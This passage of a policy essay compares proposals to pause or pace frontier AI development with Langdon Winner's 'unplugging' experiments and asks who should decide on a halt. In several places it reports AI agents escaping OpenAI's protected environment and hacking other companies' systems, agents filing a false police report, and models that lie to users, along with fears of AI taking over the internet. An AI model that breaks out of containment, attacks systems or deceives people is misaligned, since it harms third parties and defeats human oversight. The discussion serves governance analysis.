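The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

This condition is easier to check than a scientific consensus, but it measures the government's readiness rather than the safety of AI. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, and one who liked it could end the pause with weak rules. The pause could also end before anyone had learned anything new about how to control AI.

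Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, and describes it as unlikely to pass Congress. One of them, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

### Pacing is not a pause

Far more employees signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counts 1,224 signatures and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories wanted the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, as quoted by SiliconANGLE. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes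 these as tools for slowing AI if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories did not ask anyone to stop or slow down.

The letter therefore belongs with the pacing proposals only in a weak sense. Someone who expects never to need a slowdown could sign it, as could someone who wants an immediate ban, because either might want the tools. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing the frontier" as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are developed in a country or worldwide. A long enough pause would also count as pacing under this definition, whereas Amodei distinguishes the two.

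In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. The other was that a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

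His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

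In November, Amodei more bluntly called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it is possible to build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building it safely was impossible. He therefore does not support a pause, and other people who support pacing may not accept one either.

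Sanders's data-centre bill blurs the difference between slowing down and pausing. It lists Amodei among the industry leaders who have called for "regulation and reasonable pauses", and its evidence includes his remark that he would favour trying to slow down if other countries did too. Amodei later proposed slowing down, but he rejected a pause. The same list includes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who did say he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too.

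Amodei's second essay also outlines a law that would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release or internal training if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

The waiting period is the part that most resembles a halt. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve the next generation. If the wait were 60 days and a company finished such a model on 1 March, it could test the model and use it for safety research, but it would have to use an older model to develop the successor until 30 April. The responsible agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

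Amodei wants companies to spend the extra time on alignment. He believes another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also says society needs time to deliberate publicly about how people use the technology.

Lifland estimates that the waiting period alone would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, both well short of a year. These are middle values from wide ranges, and he generously assumes that the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every improvement to a model, however small. A longer wait or a blocked training run could add time, but reaching Amodei's target would depend on how often officials used those powers.

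Other critics, such as the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, object to the whole approach. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to 50. He revises that to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), after learning that Anthropic itself would try waiting only 14 days.

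The analogy is persuasive if the driver learns nothing on the way. Amodei would presumably answer that developers learn more about what lies ahead from each new model, so driving slowly with good instruments is safer than it looks. He and his critics disagree partly about how much developers can learn from one model before they build the next, and 14 days gives them little time to learn.

### Pause first, then negotiate

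The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research and development. Lifland writes that it would be best to start as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The two countries should then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. Lifland names the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues as one possible model for the deal and the group's own plan as another. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, American companies would resume development, but as slowly as they could without losing.

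This proposal belongs to more than one of the families. It starts with a pause of no fixed length, which ends when the talks do. If the talks succeed, a slowdown or a ban replaces the pause. If they fail, the pause gives way to pacing, adopted reluctantly. The proposal aims to prevent the building of AI that could destroy humanity until people know with high confidence how to build it safely.

The group supports much of Amodei's programme, including risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It also supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. They disagree mainly over how much time alignment needs. Amodei hopes for a year or two, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States is not that far ahead of China, so Lifland concludes that a domestic slowdown would probably not be enough.

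If a pause lasts as long as the talks, the country that is behind could prolong the talks while it catches up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, so American negotiators would have had to set themselves a deadline. Lifland's willingness to resume development would reduce the temptation to stall, if China believed it.

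### AI that people already use

Most of these proposals would use the pause to do safety research, set standards, or develop ways to check that others have stopped. None would require people to find out, before the pause is lifted, how much they depend on the AI they already use.

Some proposals come close to addressing dependence on AI. The data-centre bill would prevent AI from displacing workers, and governments could make ending the draft treaty's restrictions conditional on unemployment levels. But these provisions concern workers whom employers no longer need, rather than people who can no longer do without AI. The quarterly reports on data centres would cover their water and power use, but not who relies on their services. Participants in Amodei's public deliberation could choose to discuss dependence.

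The omission is understandable, because most people making these proposals want to keep existing AI. Scher and colleagues aim to preserve access to current, safe applications. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that AI could bring medical breakthroughs.

Even so, some proposals could take existing models away. Under the draft treaty, a monitored facility would have to shut down if inspectors could not verify what its chips were doing, and its users would lose whatever ran there. Scher and colleagues also accepted in November 2025 that limits on training would not be enough once somebody had trained a model that could do much of the work of AI research. Governments would then have to control how people use models too, which would require more invasive measures. Ten months later, Amodei reported that AI was already speeding up its own development. If the treaty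 came into force now, it might have to begin with those more invasive measures.

The Sanders–Casar bill could reach even further, depending on how officials read it. In the official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include AI that can match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Stan says the bill itself sets a stricter test, requiring the system to outperform people in most domains or tasks. The summary's looser wording might already cover some models on sale.

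Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with certain "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving humans or modifying their own functions. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models already lied to their users. Read literally, the clause could force companies to withdraw products that many people rely on. The new department would then be running a nationwide experiment in living without those products, with no plan to record the results.

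## Would an AI pause teach what unplugging teaches?

Few people outside the AI companies would notice the first day of a pause unless the law covered models already on sale. Chatbots would work as before, and programmers would keep their coding assistants. In one of Winner's experiments, people would notice on the first day because something they normally used would be gone.

| | Epistemological Luddism | Typical AI pause |
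|---|---|---|
| What stops | A technology people already use | Training of more capable models |
| Knowledge sought | How people depend on the technology, and whether they want it back | How to build and control later models safely |
| Who learns | The people who go without | Researchers and regulators |
| Scale | A household, an office or a town | All leading developers, preferably worldwide |
| How it ends | People reconnect the technology, change it or drop it | Developers resume training |
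| Harm feared from carrying on | A way of life nobody chose | Catastrophe, possibly human extinction |

Pause proposals aim to act before a powerful system exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would halt training above a set amount of computing. But nobody has built habits around a model that doesn't exist, so stopping its development causes no withdrawal symptoms to study. People therefore learn nothing about dependence directly from a pause, and what they learn during it depends on how they use the time.

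An AI pause and Winner's unplugging also need to be large-scale for different reasons. Advocates of a pause want all developers to stop because otherwise a rival may build the dangerous system anyway. A single company that stopped training to study its existing models could learn as much from each experiment as it would if everyone else had stopped too. In Winner's experiments, scale changes the findings, as it did when students put a very different price on quitting TikTok by themselves than on quitting it together.

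Winner's experiments in unplugging carry little risk because people can plug a telephone back in. Scher and colleagues want to ban superintelligence because they fear that nobody could switch it off. If they are right, people cannot try it for a year and then unplug it to see what it was doing to them. But if that fear is mistaken, a ban gives up the evidence from experience that Winner valued most.

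### Whether to build it, or how

Winner thought it was not enough to treat technology as a set of risks to measure and contain, but most pause proposals seem to do that. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter was meant for work on safety protocols, and the draft treaty would allow development to resume once researchers had proven safety methods. Amodei writes in the November essay that the question was always how to build AI as well as whether to, since careful choices can make the risks very small. Winner, by contrast, held that whether people use a technology matters far more than how they use it.

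The economist Gan (2026) takes this way of thinking nearly to its limit in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Gan uses a mathematical model to evaluate a slowdown by the remaining chance of catastrophe and the value of the AI services customers lose, leaving out everything else about life with AI. In the model, one policy reduces the risk from 75 percent to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of five years' services.

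If someone proved the next model perfectly safe, most people who want a pause for safety's sake would have no reason left to want one. Winner would still want to know what the model was for and what people would stop doing once they had it.

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence passes this test because of its condition about public buy-in. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord similarly thinks that most of the world should seriously consider superintelligence before anyone decides to build it, and that building it would be extraordinarily hard to justify if less than half of humanity thought it desirable. That objection would still apply if superintelligence were proven safe. Ord also points out that even a 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, but this argument is about risk, so a proof of safety would answer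 it.

So advocates of a ban can question whether to build something at all and still hold the cost-and-risk view. Scher and colleagues would forbid superintelligence outright, but mainly because they expect it to kill people. A proposal goes beyond that view only by requiring public consent. Even then, people would be deciding about a technology they have never lived with, and the AI they use every day would stay in place. Such a proposal therefore does not address Nordmann's complaint that people take existing technologies as given.

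### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem that affects both kinds of halt. While a technology is new, people can control it fairly easily, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, notes that Collingridge never set this out as a formal dilemma, and does it for him. Roughly, the argument runs:

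1. A technology is either at an early stage or at a late one.
2. At an early stage, nobody knows what to change.
3. At a late stage, people know what to change, but changing it is hard.
4. So there is no good time to control it.

The first premise is too simple, because most technologies spend years in between, when some effects are visible and change is still practical. The second also fails in many cases. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that checks the dilemma against some forty years of experience, finds that regulators have done well with new technologies whose harms work in familiar ways. For example, chemists already understand what a new engine's exhaust does. Even so, regulation usually lagged, and millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone began cleaning them up.

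Collingridge didn't think the position was hopeless either. Genus and Stirling list his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions that people can correct later, and managing how far a technology becomes entrenched. Many small units are better than a few huge ones, for example, because people can change them one at a time.

An AI pause belongs at the early stage. It keeps control easy for longer, but it doesn't reveal what the next model would do to society. Winner's experiments belong at the late stage, when the effects already exist. They show people those effects and give them an idea of how disruptive control would be, because they briefly live with the disruption. A pause helps with control and the experiments help with knowledge of the effects, but neither escapes the dilemma.

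AI is at both stages at once, since the next model is still in the laboratory while people have already rearranged their work around the current ones. *Social Control of Technological Risks* distinguishes risks that arise from research itself, where knowledge is poor but control is strong, from risks of broad and weakly defined technologies, where knowledge and control are both poor. It puts AI in the second group, which seems right for AI in use. Training a frontier model is more like the first, since it involves a few companies and a traceable supply of chips. But the article attributes strong control over research partly to public funding, and private companies pay for most frontier AI.

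While a pause held back the next model, the current ones would continue to spread. Reed summarises an interview in which an alignment researcher says that people are far from fully adopting existing models and could spend years learning to use them better. The researcher means this as reassurance that a pause would not halt economic growth. But it also means that people could come out of a ten-year pause far more dependent on today's AI than they went in. Today's AI would then be harder to control, even though the pause had kept the next model easy to control.

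A pause would be a good time to run Winner's experiments, though. METR's first trial with programmers was out of date within about a year because the tools had changed so much. If models stayed the same for a few years, researchers could study what people lose without them and publish the results while they still applied.

### Does stopping produce knowledge?

The basic argument for a pause is that safety research takes time. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, adds that this remains true even if AI systems do most of the research, because they need time too. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, distinguishes halting progress from continuing safety research during the halt and from approving the next step once it is safe. The halt is the easiest of the three to design. Approval is harder because, for instance, international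 bodies might be unable to evaluate a model unless countries shared methods they would rather keep secret.

Gan's model shows how much depends on the research. It covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control. At any moment, the danger per month is

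λ = (h + k·v) · e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having models of the current ability in use, v is the speed of progress, k is the danger of each further step, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.7 to S halves the danger. During a pause v is zero, which removes the danger of further steps, but h remains, so waiting always carries some danger.

The table gives results for a 12-month pause at the start of the period. The third row follows from Gan's figures, and the others are Gan's own results.

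| Assumptions | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| Pause, with the chips for improving AI moved to productive safety research | 15% |
| Pause, safety research teaches nothing, computing power stays constant | about 76% |
| Pause, safety research teaches nothing, computing power keeps growing | about 70% |

The 15 percent figure is not good evidence that a pause works, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Gan derived an estimate from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a strict safety regime would lower the risk from 75 to about 40 percent, so the optimistic result follows largely from an assumption that such research is effective. The model does show that the same year of waiting can remove most of the danger or slightly increase it, depending on what people learn.

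### Do safety researchers need the newest models?

One objection is that a pause stops researchers from getting the models they most need to study. Amodei made this objection in 2023, when models were too weak to show much dangerous behaviour. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concludes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that, under many assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He considers only the interests of people alive now, many of whom would die waiting for the benefits.

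If researchers learn more from stronger models, it could make sense to postpone the pause. Gan tests this by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. With that change alone, pausing at once is still best. Waiting also doesn't help much if half of what researchers learn early becomes useless later. When both are true, it is best to start the pause after about nine months, but this lowers the risk by only 48 percentage points instead of 45.

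Postponing a pause can also go badly wrong. If research stays equally productive and its findings stay useful, an extra month of pause reduces the risk until nearly 17 months into the 18-month period. After that, the models already in use are so dangerous that pausing does more harm than the research can prevent. Someone who waits for the most informative model therefore has to recognise it in time, when progress is fastest.

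The objection is also weaker against a pause now than it was in 2023, because researchers would still have every model trained before the pause, including those trained since then. If those models are as informative as Amodei believes, a pause would give researchers more time to learn from them. They would eventually run short of new things to learn, but nobody knows whether that would take one year or ten.

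Researchers could also use a pause to work on theory. The researcher in Reed's summary argues that experiments on frontier models can only approximate superintelligence using less capable systems. Newer models get closer, but conclusions about something far more capable still have to rest partly on theory, which people can work on without training anything. Theorists would eventually need to test their ideas, however, so a long pause might leave them with results that nobody could check.

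The need for newer models is a good reason to set a date for reviewing a pause, but not to avoid starting one. It is a stronger objection to the draft treaty, which could last for decades, than to a pause of a year or two.

### What piles up during a pause

The other objection is that companies would keep installing chips during a pause, so when training resumed they could make a sudden jump that left everyone less time to react than steady progress would have. People who write about AI call this an *overhang*. Ord worries that many developers would also gather just below the legal threshold, ready to race once it was lifted. Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that halting progress only to resume it in a worse position looks like a blunder.

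Chips accumulate, and so do better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines how many of a set of past innovations people could still have found under a cap on computing. It concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow the discovery of new methods dramatically. In a recent example from Lifland, Anthropic delayed the start of one large training run by six weeks but continued its research. The AI Futures Project estimates that this narrow halt postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

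The growing stock of chips also makes a pause harder to keep. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) applies a similar model to two countries that have both agreed to stop. At first, a country six months behind would need a year of secret work to catch up with the leader. Two years later, with many more chips, it would need less than six months. The leader would then have less time to discover the cheating and respond. In this example, the agreement is no longer worth keeping after about 19 months. If both sides also do verified safety research, it lasts about 25 months, and if monitoring costs half as much, about 32. The figures depend on assumed costs and benefits, but a pause that relies on a fixed inspection regime seems likely to weaken over time.

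A pause followed by a jump need not be more dangerous than no pause. In the last row of the earlier table, the risk falls to 70 percent even though nobody learns anything about safety. After a year the lab has four times the computing power, so it gets through the later, more dangerous stages faster and spends less time exposed at each. This result assumes that a step carries the same danger however quickly a lab takes it. Critics worry about a jump because they doubt this assumption. If people need time to notice and correct mistakes, faster steps are more dangerous and the benefit could disappear.

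Governments could also prevent the jump by limiting how fast developers restart. In Gan's main scenario, a lab that has waited a year can return to its original pace by using an eighth of its computing power for research instead of half, leaving the rest for customers or safety work. Limiting the restart requires regulators to keep enforcing rules after the pause officially ends, so a pause needs rules for the restart as well as a condition for lifting it.

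Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose moving chips to other work instead of stopping completely. In their example, the share of a company's computing that goes to making AI more capable falls from 64 to 19 percent, while the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the most rapid phase of AI progress by a year. The company would still own the chips and could switch them back if the rule lapsed. Serving far more customers would also make more people dependent on current models, and this dependence is the problem Winner's remedy addresses.

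### Two weeks without AI: an illustration

An unplugging trial for AI might work as follows. Suppose a software company has two similar offices of 40 programmers each, and AI writes most of their code. One office works without AI for two weeks while the other carries on as usual. A few months later they swap. The whole office has to disconnect together, because otherwise people would ask a colleague to put their question to the AI.

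Before anyone knows which office goes first, the company fixes the list of tasks for both periods. METR's volunteers held back work they did not want to do without AI, and a fixed list makes that harder. The programmers also write down what they expect to find difficult. During the two weeks, the company records:

- how many tasks they finish and how many mistakes reviewers find, without telling the reviewers which office did the work
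- what they wanted to ask the AI, and what they did instead
- which jobs stop altogether
- how much work they put off until the AI comes back

Dependence would be measured by how far the programmers' output falls below its level before they had AI. If they finished 50 comparable tasks a week before they had AI (p0), 110 with it (p1) and 40 in the second week without it (p2), they would have lost 70 tasks a week, but only 10 of those would count as dependence created by the AI. Using the second week leaves out some of the initial confusion. The company could decide beforehand that anything below 45 tasks counts as dependence, and it should also decide what result would show that the AI is worth having.

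The company's old records cover only people who worked there before AI arrived. Newer programmers may never have worked without AI, so the company would have to compare them with similar beginners trained without it, if it could find any.

A low p2 could also have two different causes. The programmers may have lost skill, or they may be as good as ever but unable to understand a large amount of code that no person wrote. To tell these apart, the company could give them some tasks in a small, unfamiliar program written by people and others in its own AI-written code. If they do well on the first and badly on the second, their dependence on AI comes mostly from the code. Training would not help much then, and the company would need simpler programs, or at least someone who understood the ones it had.

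Winner's rule against endangering anyone excludes from the trial any software that hospitals, power stations or emergency services rely on. The company would keep an AI available for urgent security repairs and log every use to learn where it could not manage without one. A named person outside the trial could restore access at any time, and would have to if a serious fault remained unfixed for a day. Programmers could refuse to take part, and their results would not affect their pay. At the end they would discuss which uses of AI they wanted back, and on what terms.

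Two weeks is too short to show whether lost skills return or how an office would reorganise if the AI were gone for good, especially since everyone would know it was coming back. The office would also still be using software that other companies had written with AI, so the trial could not show what would happen if a whole industry disconnected. The companies most dependent on AI would be the least likely to volunteer.

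An AI company could run the same trial in its own research laboratory, where the results would also be relevant to pacing. The difference between p1 and p2 would give a direct estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, which forecasters now have to infer. Replacing the newest model with an older one, instead of removing AI, would show roughly how much a waiting period like Amodei's slows a laboratory down. The company would not learn from either version whether its next model was safe to build.

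## Who would decide on an AI pause?

Someone has to start an AI pause, and someone has to end it. Most proposals give both jobs to governments, companies or scientists.

| Proposal | Who would start the halt | Who would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | AI companies, or governments if the companies refused | Not specified |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Not specified | Scientists and the public |
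| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | Governments, led by the United States and China | The same governments, guided by alignment researchers |
| Sanders's data-centre bill | Congress | Congress |
| Sanders–Casar pause on advanced AI | Congress | A new federal department |
| Amodei's waiting period | Congress, by setting the rule | Nobody, since the time runs out unless an agency extends it |
| AI Futures Project | The US government | American and Chinese negotiators |

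Winner's 2003 testimony on nanotechnology suggests three tests for such arrangements. The public should be involved before products reach the market. People should work out what they need before they choose the technical means. Advisers should have no stake that might skew their advice. In the version that NetFuture printed, Winner also calls the public the "ultimate stakeholders", since they pay for the research and live with the results. He presumably used "disinterested" to describe citizens with no more to gain or lose than anyone else, since the outcome would affect all of them. That rules out an AI executive but not someone who uses a chatbot.

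Applying these tests to AI is an extrapolation. Winner later gave a lecture for the Tech Policy Lab on whether technology assessment could be revived in a society that accepts whatever Silicon Valley produces, but its abstract does not mention AI.

### Companies and the charge of regulatory capture

For now, company leaders mostly decide whether to pause AI. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that President Trump has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, though he has said he is open to more guardrails.

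Amodei thinks good practices can spread between companies without anyone ordering it, which he calls the "Race to the Top" in his November essay. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few of these conversations, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This gives some outsiders influence, but mainly people whom AI companies want to hire. It also works best for practices that a company would rather adopt than lose recruits over, and a company would probably rather lose recruits than hold back a profitable model. Anthropic would also be judging whether AI had become too dangerous to keep building while its own revenue was at stake.

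Employees learn what a new model can do before the public does, but their pay depends on the company's success. Some give up that pay, such as the researcher Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic over safety fears, according to *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026). The employees who signed the July letter asked the US government to prepare for the decision and did not claim it for themselves.

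Amodei wants democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules or the agency meant to restrain it, and Winner counted it among his examples of reverse adaptation. The charge has some basis, because companies that help write rules can make them suit themselves, and audits and risk assessments take a larger share of a small company's budget than of a large one's.

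But parts of the plan would fall hardest on Anthropic and its closest rivals. The waiting period applies only to models far more capable than their predecessors, which only a leading company can build, and the government could also block that company's releases. It would be odd for Anthropic to ask for these rules if it only wanted to keep newcomers out. A rule that benefits the company that proposed it can also still prevent a disaster. And if companies policed themselves instead, they would have at least as much control as a captured regulator would give them.

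People who want a halt also worry about regulatory capture. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which the Future of Life Institute published in March 2026, includes the principle that AI companies must not have "undue influence over rules that govern them". People who fear capture may therefore want fewer rules, or rules written by people outside the industry.

### Presidents, legislators and the UN

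Senator Sanders has told audiences that Congress was "asleep at the wheel" on AI under both parties. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Chinese President Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Steve Bannon, a strategist in Trump's first White House, thinks Congress would take too long to slow AI down and wants the president to act alone.

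A president could probably order a pause faster than Congress could pass one, but would consult fewer people, and the next president could reverse the order just as quickly. A law involves more people and is harder to undo. Legislators also face re-election, so the public has some say, though a voter who cares about AI has to choose between candidates who differ on many other issues.

World leaders discussed AI at the UN General Assembly in the week of 21 September 2026. Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, gives a campaigner's account in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. On Monday, a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that people must keep control of AI. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme for governing AI. On Wednesday, Sam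 Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents.

AI agents had hacked Delangue's company that summer during an OpenAI test, so the Council heard from a victim as well as from developers. But all three men run AI companies, so none would meet Winner's requirement of having no stake. Aguirre welcomed the calls for pacing but asked every country for firmer measures, including licences, criminal liability for executives, and a halt to the most dangerous work, above all AI that improves itself.

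The results so far are modest. Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The hotline could be useful in an emergency, but it is far less than the treaty Sanders wanted.

### A judge in San Francisco

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California court. According to Swenson, the nonprofits want a judge to stop these companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Congress had not imposed such a halt. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, represents the nonprofits.

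Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July attack, in which hundreds of AI agents got out of OpenAI's protected environment and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI took days to notice. The complaint also lists an attempt to hack a university library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs are suing under a California law against unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they call five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and AI that improves itself. By 13 November, no defendant had replied and no court had ruled.

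The plaintiffs also object that no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products as "inevitable". In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) similarly accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Winner disliked talk of inevitability because it implies that people who have only just heard about a change have no legitimate part in negotiating it.

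A lawsuit has an advantage over a declaration or an open letter because the companies have to answer it. A judge should also have no stake in the outcome. But the public takes part only through four unelected organisations and a judge, since juries do not normally decide requests for an injunction. The judge must decide whether the companies are breaking the law, not what people want AI for, so a court could find that developing superintelligence is lawful even if nearly everyone opposed it.

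### Forty-one votes on data centres

Voters had a more direct say on 3 November 2026, though on data centres rather than AI models. CNBC, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), counted 41 local measures in 10 states and described them all as restrictions on building data centres, but *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that 13 would have helped or endorsed them. Voters defeated those 13 and approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres. The industry's one success was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of certain developments.

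The 27 included five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, all three in Maine. Two gave voters the right to approve certain large future projects. Nine of the 41 measures were purely advisory.

The campaigns were largely about bills, water and pollution. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists worries about water, electricity, land use, and noise from cooling systems and generators. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), an organiser in northern Florida says that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door. Some voters had AI itself in mind, since *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also mentions AI's economic impact. But the results are poor evidence that voters want to pause AI because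 it is dangerous, since someone who fears superintelligence could have voted the same way as someone who only wants cheaper electricity.

Even so, these votes do fairly well on Winner's tests. Many residents voted before the data centre was built, and citizens proposed more than half of the measures. Mahoney writes that Black environmental activists, who have fought such projects for years, want a real say in whether polluting facilities get built at all, as well as protection from the pollution. That demand is closer than most pause proposals to Winner's question of whether to use a technology. Residents have a stake in their water supply, but it is the ordinary kind of stake that Winner wanted represented.

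But a town's vote binds only that town, and the developer can try the next one. If enough towns refused, the shortage of sites might slow AI everywhere, although hardly anyone would have voted on that. That would be drift in Winner's sense, and people who want a slowdown might be tempted to overlook how it came about.

### What would count as public support?

The public-support condition in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence does well on the first two of Winner's tests, because people could refuse superintelligence before anyone built it, and for any reason. But someone would have to decide when support was strong enough. Support from 55 percent of Americans might count as strong or weak, and it would not show what people in India or Nigeria wanted. Public support could also change within a year.

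Polls are the cheapest way to find out what the public thinks, but their results depend heavily on the question. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) describes a survey of 1,004 likely US voters on 19 and 20 February 2026. Shown pairs of opposing statements, more than eight in ten respondents backed human oversight of AI systems, rejected what the institute calls "fast-and-loose development" and wanted AI companies held accountable for harm.

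With about a thousand respondents, the sampling error is only about three percentage points, which is too small to explain such large majorities. The choice of statements might explain them, since few people would defend development described to them as fast and loose. The findings also don't measure support for a pause, because a voter can want human oversight and still want AI to advance as quickly as possible.

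In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 percent of Ohio respondents favoured a temporary ban on new data-centre construction, according to Trapnell. But the question was about buildings rather than AI itself, and the poll took place during an election campaign about data centres.

People may also answer a poll without having thought about the subject. In the 2008 forum on human enhancement, more than half of the participants had no opinion on its risks and benefits until they deliberated. A *deliberative poll* questions a random sample of people, lets them hear evidence and discuss it, and then questions them again. It would suit the statement's condition better than an ordinary poll, though someone would still have to decide how much support was enough.

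### Assemblies

The Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly was an advocacy event, although its name suggests a body of citizens. Stan cites a *New York Times* report that several hundred people attended it in Washington on 15 September 2026. The programme in Curi includes Sanders, Bannon, Coxon, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, union leaders, actors and clergy. Another speaker, Megan Garcia, has campaigned to protect children from social media and AI since her son died by suicide following conversations with a chatbot.

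The speakers disagreed about most other things, so their agreement on AI carries some weight. But they came to push for a position they already held, whereas jurors are supposed to hear the evidence before they reach a view. Some also hoped to make AI an issue in the midterm elections. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, but neither she nor anyone else had to respond to the event.

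An event in Scotland came closer to deliberation. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes the Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange, a one-day discussion among 99 participants, informed by experts. It was an assembly of stakeholders, people with an interest in the subject, so it was not meant to pass Winner's third test. Its report makes recommendations to the Scottish and UK governments on AI skills, infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight. The stakeholders also thought other people should be heard, and one of their recommendations is to hold a citizens' assembly.

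Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to become part of international AI governance. In September 2026 it was still designing the community assemblies.

The least support went to the boldest demand, a British petition asking the government to hold a citizens' assembly on AI and enact everything it recommended. Parallel Parliament's page *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations* shows that the petition closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures. Most people probably never heard of it, so the number is weak evidence of what they think of assemblies. But it suggests that no large organisation was promoting a binding one.

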